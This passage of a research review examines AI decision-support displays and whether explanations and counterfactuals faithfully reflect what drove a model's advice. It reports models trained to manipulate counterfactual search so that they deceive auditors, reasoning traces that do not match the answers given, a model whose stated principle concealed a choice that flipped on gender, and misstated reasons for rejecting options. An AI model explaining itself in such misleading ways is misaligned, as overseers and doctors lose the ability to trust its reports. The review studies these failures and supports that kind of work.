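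| Srinivasan and Thomason, high trust | Reasons to doubt the advice, against none | Followed less | Apparently followed more | Higher |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Comparison with a likely mistake, against reasons for the advice | No clear change | Probably little change | No clear change |

Only the trust-based design appears to have helped both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. In the pilot and the dissent experiment, presenting the case against the advice reduced the influence of wrong advice, but apparently reduced the influence of right advice too.

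Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases and gives an argument against each of its recommendations. A doctor overrides the advice whenever she finds that argument convincing, and she always chooses correctly when the advice was wrong. If she is convinced 60% of the time whether or not the advice is right, she corrects 12 errors but overrides 48 correct recommendations, so she gets 44 cases right instead of the 80 she would have by always following the advice. If she is convinced in 60% of the wrong cases but only 10% of the right ones, she corrects 12 errors and overrides 8 correct recommendations, which leaves her with 84 cases right. With this adviser, and if all mistakes are equally serious, the arguments improve her decisions only if they convince her more than four times as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right.

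Language models do not make it easy to tell whether an objection to advice is sound. Srinivasan and Thomason instructed GPT-4o to write a convincing explanation of why an answer might be wrong, whether or not it was. Some of the explanations were still visibly weak. When the adviser correctly said that water dissolves salts because of its strong polarity, the best objection was that a low pH might help with certain salts. A reader might need to know a little chemistry to dismiss that.

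Showing an objection only when there is independent reason for doubt can make it more informative. In the experiment with Llama 3.1, the model answered each question ten times, and the counter-explanation came from an attempt that reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, there was no counter-explanation to show.

An objection is also more useful if the operator can check it. If the objection is that an asthma drug raised the patient's lactate, the doctor can look up whether the patient took it. An objection that lactate sometimes rises for harmless reasons would be just as true, but it would apply to every patient with a high reading, including those who need intensive care.

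## Is it better to give evidence and no recommendation?

An opposing argument leaves the recommendation on the screen. Miller would take it off. In his 2023 paper, Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you which decision seems right, even without being confident about it, and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other option you raise, but never gives an answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, three preferred Bluster. (Popularity is weak evidence of usefulness, as the meal experiment showed.)

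Miller calls Bluster's approach recommendation-driven support and Prudence's hypothesis-driven support. His case for Prudence starts from how a doctor reasons. She sees a patient's symptoms, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the most likely. When a system recommends intensive care, she also has to work out why it gave that answer and whether its reasoning is sound. Most explanations help with this second task, which she can complete to her own satisfaction while thinking very little about the patient.

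The argument also relies on research into how good decision-makers work. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. So Miller wants software to supply that evidence for whatever option the doctor has in mind. He thinks asking her to decide before she sees the advice does not go far enough, because the software still gives her a recommendation, only later.

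His example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions, with seven possible diagnoses. The software highlights the three most likely without ranking them. If the dermatologist selects basal cell carcinoma, she reads that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can do the same for the other two.

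Narrowing seven diagnoses to three is still a kind of advice, and a dermatologist may find it harder to notice and reject than a recommendation. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more mental effort. He proposes the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore.

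### How to weigh a piece of evidence

One way to build such a display is to give each piece of evidence a weight:

weight of evidence = ln [ P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | rival) ]

The numerator is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the denominator is its probability if the rival is true. A positive weight means the evidence favours the hypothesis, a negative weight means it favours the rival, and zero means it favours neither.

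In the hospital example, the hypothesis is that the patient needs intensive care, and the rival hypothesis is that a monitored ward is enough. The percentages below are invented.

| Finding | Share of intensive-care patients who had it | Share of ward patients who had it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate of 4 or more | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.10 |
| Breathing rate of 20 or more | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | +0.22 |
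| Alert | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The logarithm lets the doctor add the weights instead of multiplying the ratios. The weights add up to +0.63, which means that this combination of findings is about 1.9 times as likely in a patient who needs intensive care as in one who does not. Adding them is correct only if the findings are independent within each group of patients. If a high lactate and fast breathing usually occur together, the sum counts much of the same evidence twice.

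A doctor who knows that an asthma drug fully explains the patient's lactate level can cross out the lactate's weight. The total then falls to −0.47, and the evidence favours the ward. She could not make that correction if she were given only a recommendation of intensive care.

But a positive total does not mean that the hypothesis is probable. Suppose only one in five such patients needs intensive care, so the odds before the findings are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 1.9 raises the probability to only about 32%. An adviser that took this into account would probably estimate that the patient could go to the ward, while a display of the weights alone would look like a case for intensive care. If the display also includes the starting odds, the doctor can combine them with the weights to get the adviser's estimate. She then has something close to a recommendation, although it took her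 longer to reach and she has seen each step.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies weights of evidence to images of skin lesions, so users can see what counts for and against each diagnosis. Kornowicz (2024) noted in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that nobody had yet tested the tool with users.

### House prices with and without an answer

In 2024, Le and colleagues published the first test of hypothesis-driven support. They asked 302 online participants to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, were low, medium or high in price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same kind of evidence but wasn't told which price range it supported. The hypothesis-driven group saw evidence for and against each price range but no prediction.

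| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence on all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Differed from the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures the squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what was true, so it penalises confident mistakes most. The hypothesis-driven group had the best score, and its members took no longer than the others. Their answers matched far fewer of the model's wrong predictions than the answers of people who saw those predictions, but also differed from slightly more of its right ones. Discrimination (d′), which measures how well people separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, is 0.28 for the group that saw predictions and 0.61 for the hypothesis-driven group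 when calculated from these averages. Because the hypothesis-driven group never saw the predictions, its figure describes agreement with hidden predictions, not overrides.

Le and colleagues chose the 12 houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. If the same changes applied to an adviser that is right in 80 of 100 cases, people would match about 4 fewer of its wrong answers and about 5 fewer of its right ones. The gain disappears once the adviser is right about 76% of the time. It would disappear at a lower accuracy if some people who avoided the model's wrong price range chose another wrong one.

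In a second experiment, 95 people also explained their choices in writing. The hypothesis-driven group, who saw evidence on every price range, referred to the evidence more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two ranges had similar support. But for one house whose price was high, all the evidence favoured medium, and everyone in this group chose medium.

### Evidence at the press of a button

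Kornowicz's own experiment came closer to Prudence, because people had to ask for the evidence. The 375 participants in Germany each saw 20 characteristics, such as age and education, of four real people and estimated how likely each person was to earn more than the median income. Participants could earn up to £6 for accuracy. The model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool. Bar charts and short texts showed which characteristics had pushed its estimate up or down.

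| Display | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Kornowicz found no statistically significant difference in accuracy among the five groups, although the group that could request evidence had the worst average and the group with a plain recommendation had the best. Each person made only four judgements, so the averages are noisy. People who never request the evidence are in the same position as people without AI, so it would be surprising if merely having the option had made them less accurate.

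About 63% of participants who had the buttons opened the evidence on both sides for all four people. They usually opened one side within seconds of the other, which doesn't look much like testing a hypothesis. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned three characteristics on average, and those with any kind of AI help mentioned two or fewer. Kornowicz suspects that they left some of the thinking to the AI, even when it gave no answer.

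The two experiments differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. Le and colleagues showed the evidence from the start, used only six features, and offered three possible answers. Kornowicz's participants had only two answers, so evidence against one was automatically evidence for the other, and they had less to gain from seeing the evidence on each option.

### How much evidence is enough

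Even if accuracy stays the same, people may need less evidence to reach a conclusion. Benk and Miller tested this with 290 people, who looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some words were meant to mislead. The simulated advice was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, and each of the other four had a different display. The table shows how far each display moved the threshold (c) for saying a theme was present. A negative number means people required less evidence.

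| Display | Change in threshold, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor discrimination differed significantly between the groups. All three displays with a recommendation lowered the threshold, and the fall was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Letting people explore other interpretations beside the recommendation did not undo the shift, which is discouraging for designs that keep the advice and add alternatives. People shown only the evidence had a threshold close to that of people without AI, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation.

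The shifts for evidence alone and for a plain recommendation differ by 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06. If the groups were of similar size, that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is much clearer, at 0.25.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but a lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. Their estimated baseline was 1.16, where zero would be neutral, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. If someone had a d′ of 2, a figure chosen for illustration, lowering the threshold from 1.16 to 0.97 would help them find about 51 of 100 themes that were present instead of 44, and they would wrongly accept about one more of 100 that were absent. One more false accusation may be too many for a forensic analyst deciding whether a suspect matches, but one more false alarm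 could be well worth it for a doctor who would find more treatable infections.

The result also bears on overrides only indirectly, because the threshold is for saying "the theme is present", whatever the AI recommends. A person with a lower threshold is more likely to go along with the AI when it wrongly recommends "present", but more likely to override it when it wrongly recommends "absent". To learn whether recommendations weaken the power to override, researchers would need a separate threshold for rejecting advice, like the one used for Asha and Ben.

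Participants who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling when a theme was present, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection. But the participants were members of the public whose knowledge of word puzzles varied, and such knowledge is very different from a forensic analyst's training.

### The vehicle task without the advice

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff and colleagues gave 142 students 120 missions of the Australian vehicle task. The system recommended a vehicle in only half of the missions. Some students had only the map and the basic figures, while others also had charts comparing the vehicles at one of two levels of detail. The researchers expected the charts to help more when there was no recommendation, because students would have more reason to study them.

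Students with recommendations were slightly faster and chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions, compared with 85% for students without them. The recommendations themselves were right in 82.5% of missions, so students who received them did better than the system alone. Adding charts to the recommendations raised accuracy significantly, to 91%, but charts made no clear difference without a recommendation, when students who had them got 86% right.

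The experiment did not show the predicted advantage for information alone. It also does not establish that information needs a recommendation to be useful, because the benefit of the charts did not differ significantly between the two halves of the experiment.

One other result from the experiment slightly supports Miller's argument. After each mission, students with charts had to say whether the information in them was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant and suggests that students examined the charts more closely when they had no answer to accept. But this one-point gain is smaller than the four-point loss of accuracy in the decision itself. The students also learned after every mission whether they had been right, which may have kept them alert in both halves of the experiment.

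### Pilots and trauma teams

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose where to land in three situations: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination. All four groups had a table of nearby airports. The first group had no AI help. The second received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. The third had continuous support, in which the system highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red from normal flight onwards but never recommended an airport. The fourth had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

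In the last situation, Hamburg airport had closed and the system's top recommendation was Hanover. That was a poor choice because much of Hamburg's other traffic was heading there too, which the system left out. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic, as did six of eight with recommendations, four of eight with continuous support, and three of eight with both. Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group without AI. The two-pilot difference between recommendations and continuous support is far too small to show that either is safer.

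The highlights misled pilots too. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, which was a reasonable option. Pilots without highlights mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Many of those who saw the highlights found the red hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe. Evidence against one option can evidently steer people towards another, even without a recommendation.

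Continuous support did not slow pilots down. After the engine failure, all three groups with AI decided faster than the group without it, by 85 to 119 seconds on average, though the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues think that pilots with continuous support could prepare a plan during normal flight and use a later recommendation to confirm or challenge it. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with both kinds of help were on average 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this difference also missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

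In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 trauma clinicians listened to reports on injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One AI display summarised the findings as they came in. Another gave the same summary and added a recommendation, which was right 75% of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI, a statistically significant difference. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not significant. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that adding the recommendation helped.

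Because the recommendation came last, most clinicians had already chosen an answer when it appeared. In 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, Mastrianni and colleagues saw clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one only twice after seeing it. In about a third of all decisions with this display, the clinician moved on without seeing the recommendation. A late recommendation did little harm here, and several clinicians said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them reconsider.

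### What could explain the disagreement?

| Study | Operators | How often the AI was wrong | Support without a recommendation | Compared with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Lay people | 50% | Evidence for and against each option | More accurate |
| Kornowicz | Lay people | 25% | Evidence for and against, shown or on request | No clear difference |
| Benk and Miller | Lay people | 30% | Evidence to explore | Equally accurate, slower |
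| Gegoff and colleagues | Students | 17.5% | Charts of both vehicles | Less accurate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pilots | One scenario with a poor recommendation | Warnings about each airport | Slightly fewer errors, could be chance |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Trauma clinicians | 25% | Summary of findings | No clear difference |

The AI's accuracy may explain more of these results than the style of support does. Evidence alone looked best when the model was wrong half the time, and worst when the recommendation was right in more than four missions out of five. That pattern would make sense if a recommendation mainly moves people towards the AI's answer. This is only a plausible guess, because the six studies differ in many other ways. An experiment could test it by giving both kinds of support with a more accurate and a less accurate model.

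The type of task probably explains the results better than the time available. Miller excludes decisions that leave no time to explore, so the trauma result does not count heavily against him. But Kornowicz's participants could take as long as they liked and had money at stake, and they still did no better with evidence. In the vehicle task, the answer follows from a calculation, and a second opinion on the result is useful in itself. Evidence has more scope to help with a diagnosis that has several plausible answers, because it can help tell them apart.

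Miller's approach ought to suit experts, who have their own hypotheses and know facts that the model lacks. The pilots fit this expectation, because the system had missed their general knowledge of air traffic. The trauma clinicians fit it less well, as do the clinicians in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Those clinicians performed best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation. None of these experiments gave experts evidence for and against each option they were considering, with time to use it, as Miller describes.

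The evidence also has to be good, and people have to be able to check it. The students could compare a chart with the map and usually noticed when the two disagreed. The people judging house prices could compare the weights only with the house's features and their own sense of what those features are worth. That was not enough when all the evidence for one house pointed to the wrong price range, and it misled everyone in the hypothesis-driven group. Removing a recommendation hides the model's conclusion but does not correct any mistake behind it. If a laboratory mislabels the patient's blood sample, the false lactate reading still adds 1.10 to the case for intensive care.

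## Are the alternatives shown the ones that shaped the advice?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the advice. When a mislabelled blood sample puts a false reading on the doctor's screen, the adviser did use that reading. But a display can also show reasons and options that played no part in the advice. Whether a displayed alternative can be faithful depends largely on where it came from.

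| Origin of the alternative | In the hospital | What the doctor can count on | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser scored it before choosing | "Monitored ward 0.58" | The score helped to decide the advice | The score may be a bad estimate |
| A separate program found it afterwards | "With a lactate of 3, the advice would not have been intensive care" | The change does alter the output, if the program checked | Other changes would too, and someone chose this one |
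| A language model wrote it when asked | "I ruled out the monitored ward because the notes do not mention oxygen" | Nothing, until someone checks it | It may be wrong about the patient, the model or both |

### A real score can be a bad estimate

Sivaraman and colleagues tested a sepsis adviser that scores up to 25 treatments and recommends the one with the highest score. Its ranked list therefore showed the same scores that determined the recommendation. The list also accurately showed near ties, which are common.

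The adviser learned the value of each treatment from records of past patients' stays, divided into four-hour steps. It used reinforcement learning, a method for finding which actions tend to lead to good outcomes later on. The software fills in a value only if clinicians had given that treatment at least six times to patients in the same state.

An invented example shows why six patients are too few. Suppose survival counts as 100 and death as −100. A common treatment saves 60% of patients in some state, so its value is 20. A rare treatment saves only 50%, so its true value is 0, but the records contain only six patients who received it. There is a 34% chance that four or more of them survived, in which case the rare treatment's estimated value would be at least 33, higher than the common treatment's. With five such rare treatments, the chance that at least one outranks the common treatment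 is 88%.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a concern, raised in research from 2019, that sepsis models may learn to recommend dangerous treatments. This could happen because, for severely ill patients, the usual treatments have consistently low values, while rarer ones may have high but noisy values. The bar colours in Sivaraman and colleagues' chart gave clinicians some protection by showing when a treatment was rare.

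More records would reduce the noise but not the bias. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look worse than their readings suggest, those patients will die more often and the drug will get a low estimated value. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that such confounding makes estimates unreliable, and notes that a policy of giving no drugs at all has sometimes scored well against current practice. According to *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), missing dose records also shift the estimated value of each action, because the software treats the patient as having received less treatment.

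To test an adviser of this kind, researchers average the outcomes of past patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors acted as the adviser would have. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how a terrible adviser can pass this test. An adviser that never treats critical patients, for example, would disagree with real doctors, who almost always treat them. These patients' records would therefore get almost no weight, and most of the deaths would barely affect the average.

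*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to such criticism by the developers of the original sepsis model, accepts that this kind of evaluation is very difficult and that little can be inferred where the model and the clinicians chose differently. But those are the cases in which a doctor has to consider an override. A ranked list can accurately show her that another treatment's estimated value was almost as high, while giving her little reason to believe that either estimate is right.

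### Many true counterfactuals, one on the screen

The sepsis display also included an explanation constructed afterwards, a chart of five measurements that did not come from the adviser's own calculations. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate classifier to imitate how the adviser assigns patients to states, then used SHAP to find the measurements that most influenced the classifier. They note that the choice of technique can strongly affect which measurements appear, and that their combination gave simpler and more clinically sensible explanations than others they tried. But if the adviser had grouped patients in a way that made no clinical sense, a preference for sensible explanations could have hidden the problem.

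A program that searches for counterfactuals can run the altered case through the adviser itself, rather than an imitation, and confirm that the output changes. However, many different changes may pass this test.

Amgoud and Cooper illustrate this with a toy system that decides where to take a friend. It uses the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing), which gives nine possible cases. For a friend who likes climbing on a mild day, it chooses the mountain. Seven of the other eight cases lead to the beach or the cinema, so this one decision has seven true counterfactuals. Four of them change a single fact, because the day could have been hot or freezing, or the friend could have preferred reading or skiing.

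A counterfactual that is true in one case can also be false in another. On a freezing day, the toy system sends a reader to the cinema and a skier to the mountain. "If she had liked skiing, it would not have been the cinema" is true that day, but on a mild day the system sends skiers to the cinema too. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give an answer, build it only from new values, and also guarantee that those values would rule out the decision whatever the other facts were. In the hospital, a doctor who remembers "a lactate under 3 means no intensive care" will be wrong about a patient with a lactate of 2.9 and a breathing rate of 30, whose score is 4.45.

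The developer determines which counterfactual appears by choosing the distance measure or accepting the software's default. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) point out in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that the right measure depends heavily on the use and may require specialist knowledge, but many toolkits default to a standard mathematical distance.

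This choice can hide a disputed factor. Suppose the hospital's first adviser also added 0.6 to the score of privately insured patients. A privately insured patient with a lactate of 4 and a breathing rate of 14 would score 2 + 1.4 + 0.6 = 4, and the adviser would recommend intensive care. Any one of three changes would reverse the recommendation: a lactate of 3, a breathing rate of 9, or no private insurance. The doctor would want to know about the insurance, but the software might show her only the lactate change, which would be accurate. A developer could cause this by setting a large penalty on changes to insurance, or by excluding it from the search. The motive might be innocent, as it is when a recourse tool leaves out an applicant's age.

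The choice of target can favour an option in the same way. A small change in the patient might be enough to change the second adviser's recommendation from intensive care to the monitored ward, while only a large one would change it to the general ward. If the display gave only the change needed for the general ward, the recommendation of intensive care would look more secure than it is.

Developers could also build the deception into the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models to exploit the way search programs work. These programs often improve a candidate step by step, so a slightly different starting case can lead to a very different answer. In tests with loan and crime data, the models looked fair to an auditor who compared the changes that different groups would need. But after a slight alteration to the input, the search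 found changes for one group that were up to 20 times easier. The study demonstrated what a dishonest developer could do to people seeking a better outcome for themselves. An operator faces a related risk, because a search that misses the easy change will make the advice look harder to reverse than it is.

Honest developers may not find the closest counterfactual either. In their review of known results, Artelt and colleagues report that a program can find it efficiently for a simple weighted sum, like the hospital's first adviser, or for a single decision tree. For neural networks and many systems that combine several models, the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in a reasonable time. Artelt and colleagues also prove that, for several kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result even within an exponentially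 large factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

These are worst-case results, and the new proofs do not cover continuous measurements such as lactate. Artelt and colleagues accept that quick, imperfect searches often produce useful counterfactuals, and they suggest aiming for a reasonable one instead of the best. But a counterfactual that works without being the closest always overstates how much would have to change, so the advice looks more robust to the operator than it is. It is therefore safer to label the counterfactual on screen "a change that would alter the advice" than "the smallest change".

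### Asking a language model what would change its answer

A hospital that uses a language model as its adviser can ask the model what would change its advice, instead of running a search. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers are true. Seven models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had two to four features, and the researchers obtained a prediction for every possible combination of values, so they knew exactly which changes would flip each model's answer.

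The researchers then asked each model to alter a case so that the model would have given the other answer. An alteration was valid if the model did give that answer when it saw the altered case in a fresh conversation, and minimal if no smaller alteration would have worked.

When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid ones, with an average of 97% on the income task, but the changes were much too large. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were valid every time, yet on the heart disease task they exceeded the smallest change that would have worked by an average of half the range of the data. When asked what would have made a house expensive, o3 often proposed the largest house the data allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small.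 Validity on the income task fell to 36%, and no model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

In the hospital, the first failure would be a statement like "With a lactate of 0.5 and a breathing rate of 8, I would not have recommended intensive care." That is true of almost any patient who is well. The second would be a statement like "With a lactate of 3.8, I would not have recommended intensive care." This is false, because the score would still be 3.9, but it sounds more informative than the first. A doctor who believed it might reject good advice over a small measurement error.

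The models trained to reason step by step picked the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time, so an inability to compare distances does not explain the failures. Unstable answers do not explain them either. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed with every wording. The models probably failed because they did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to do so, and it often discussed the prediction as if some other system had made it. Telling the model to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in a separate conversation.

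Larger models do better at part of this task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit texts so that the models' own classification of them would change. The texts were film reviews and short passages that might or might not support a statement. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across all the tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

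This does not overturn the earlier result, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text the edit preserved, not how close it came to the smallest edit that would have worked. One of their examples changes "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit is short and changes the model's classification, but it doesn't show how much praise a review needs before the model classifies it as positive.

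In one version of the same experiment, the models first listed the words behind their decision and then changed only those. The edits looked more convincing, since they were usually smaller and closer to the words that human readers had marked as important, but they did not flip the models' answers more reliably. With the largest Qwen model, the success rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that users should test such explanations instead of assuming they are true. Testing a stated input change is easy. The software can run the altered case through the model before showing it to the doctor, and discard it if the answer stays the same.

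### Supplying the fact that a rejected option lacked

Researchers can also ask a model why it rejected an option. If its stated reason is that the option lacked some fact, they can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using small open models that answered questions by choosing among short profiles, many of them of films. In one case, a Llama model's stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was about a Chilean football season instead.

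In the first set of tests, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose among four options. In 25 cases, the missing fact moved the choice to the edited option and an irrelevant sentence did not. In 7 cases, the reverse happened. The odds ratio of 3.57 (25/7) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the net difference of 18 cases was slightly under 5% of the total of about 380.

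Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to test a different prediction, that if a model was looking for a date of death, adding one should also help an option the model had not mentioned. The results leaned that way, by 17 cases to 6, but were not significant after correction. A version with six options showed a significant effect, but the effect depended on one of the three models. In a separate test with three other models, neither comparison was significant.

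The strongest result came from adding sentences unrelated to the stated reasons. In the six-option version, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to an option the model had not mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. Some of the apparent effect of a missing fact may therefore come from disturbing the text about a close rival. The inserted facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences, and the main effect weakened when Rastogi compared only the pairs most alike in fluency.

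A choice that stays the same after a new fact comes in doesn't prove the stated reason was false. A doctor might reject the monitored ward because nobody had recorded the patient's oxygen level, then learn the level is dangerously low and reject the ward again for a better reason. A changed choice doesn't prove the reason was true either, since a new fact can legitimately change which answer is best.

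A simpler check, comparing the adviser's factual claims with the source text, may be more useful to an operator. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the reason given was that a profile lacked a fact it actually contained. This figure seems to come from a pilot with 40 questions, so it is a rough estimate. Catching such an error requires no theory of how the model works. If the adviser says the notes do not mention oxygen, the doctor can read the notes or have a program search them.

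In the pilot, the models gave these reasons unprompted for 21% of questions and when asked directly for 73%, while their accuracy stayed at about 68% either way. A display that always includes a reason for each rejected option will therefore contain many reasons that the model would not otherwise have written.

### Stronger models, tested differently

Rastogi's six main models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and hospitals are likely to use much more capable ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They studied explanations in general, not reasons for rejecting an option.

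Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar real case that differed in at most two features. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

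If the observers were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations were also more informative than the ones other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

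Explanations led all five observers to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases with the weakest model and 6% to 9% with the commercial ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

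That principle is respectable, but it would have badly misled a doctor about the adviser. The average result is more encouraging than Mayne's 2025 findings, but the two tests measure different abilities. A model can give an observer a useful general idea of what it weighs even if it can't state the exact lactate reading at which its advice would change. The observers were language models, and doctors might gain more or less from the same explanations.

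Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may compare several options. The text need not have determined the answer, so the adviser may not have weighed a monitored ward before choosing, even if one appears there. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the written reasoning of 12 open models. They counted a result as faithful only if the reasoning and the answer were consistent with each other, both with and without the insertion, and the insertion changed the reasoning's conclusion, the answer, or both. By this standard, 49.7% of results were unfaithful.

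The standard is strict, because a model that detected the inserted mistake and kept its original conclusion would also fail. However, most failures were inconsistencies, such as reasoning that supported one answer followed by a different one. Accuracy predicted faithfulness poorly, and adding reinforcement learning to the models' training sometimes reduced their faithfulness but not their accuracy. Han and colleagues did not test whether the options discussed in the reasoning had been real contenders.

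### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-explanation, developers could add a reward for it. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, with models of up to 235 billion parameters. They added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The model wrote its reasoning and answered. A second model then read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the hint.

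Reasoning that led to a correct prediction became a good example for training. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, making up to ten attempts to find a version that worked. Training then made the good examples more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The aim was to make the model's reasoning show when a professor's opinion had changed the answer, not to make the model ignore professors.

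This worked well for hints. The second model's score rose by about 35 points on a measure that combines catching real influence with not reporting influence that was absent. Hase and Potts's method improved the score by 27 points in a comparison with an earlier method, which trained models to mention hints and improved it by 5. Such training could make a hospital's AI adviser more likely to disclose that a consultant's note had swayed it. A doctor could use that counterfactual, because she may know that the consultant wrote the note before the latest blood test.

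The improvement was much smaller for more general changes to a question, at about 2 points, and it did not carry over to hints against an answer. This could matter for rejected options, since a note saying that a patient does not need intensive care is a hint of that kind. A model trained this way might report what led it to recommend one option but still omit what led it to reject another.

### What a sound but unfaithful alternative can do

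*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers should treat a language model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer. Its medical example closely resembles Miller's hypothesis-driven support. Yet the paper also states that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". The two positions are compatible if acting on an explanation means relying on it as a description of the model.

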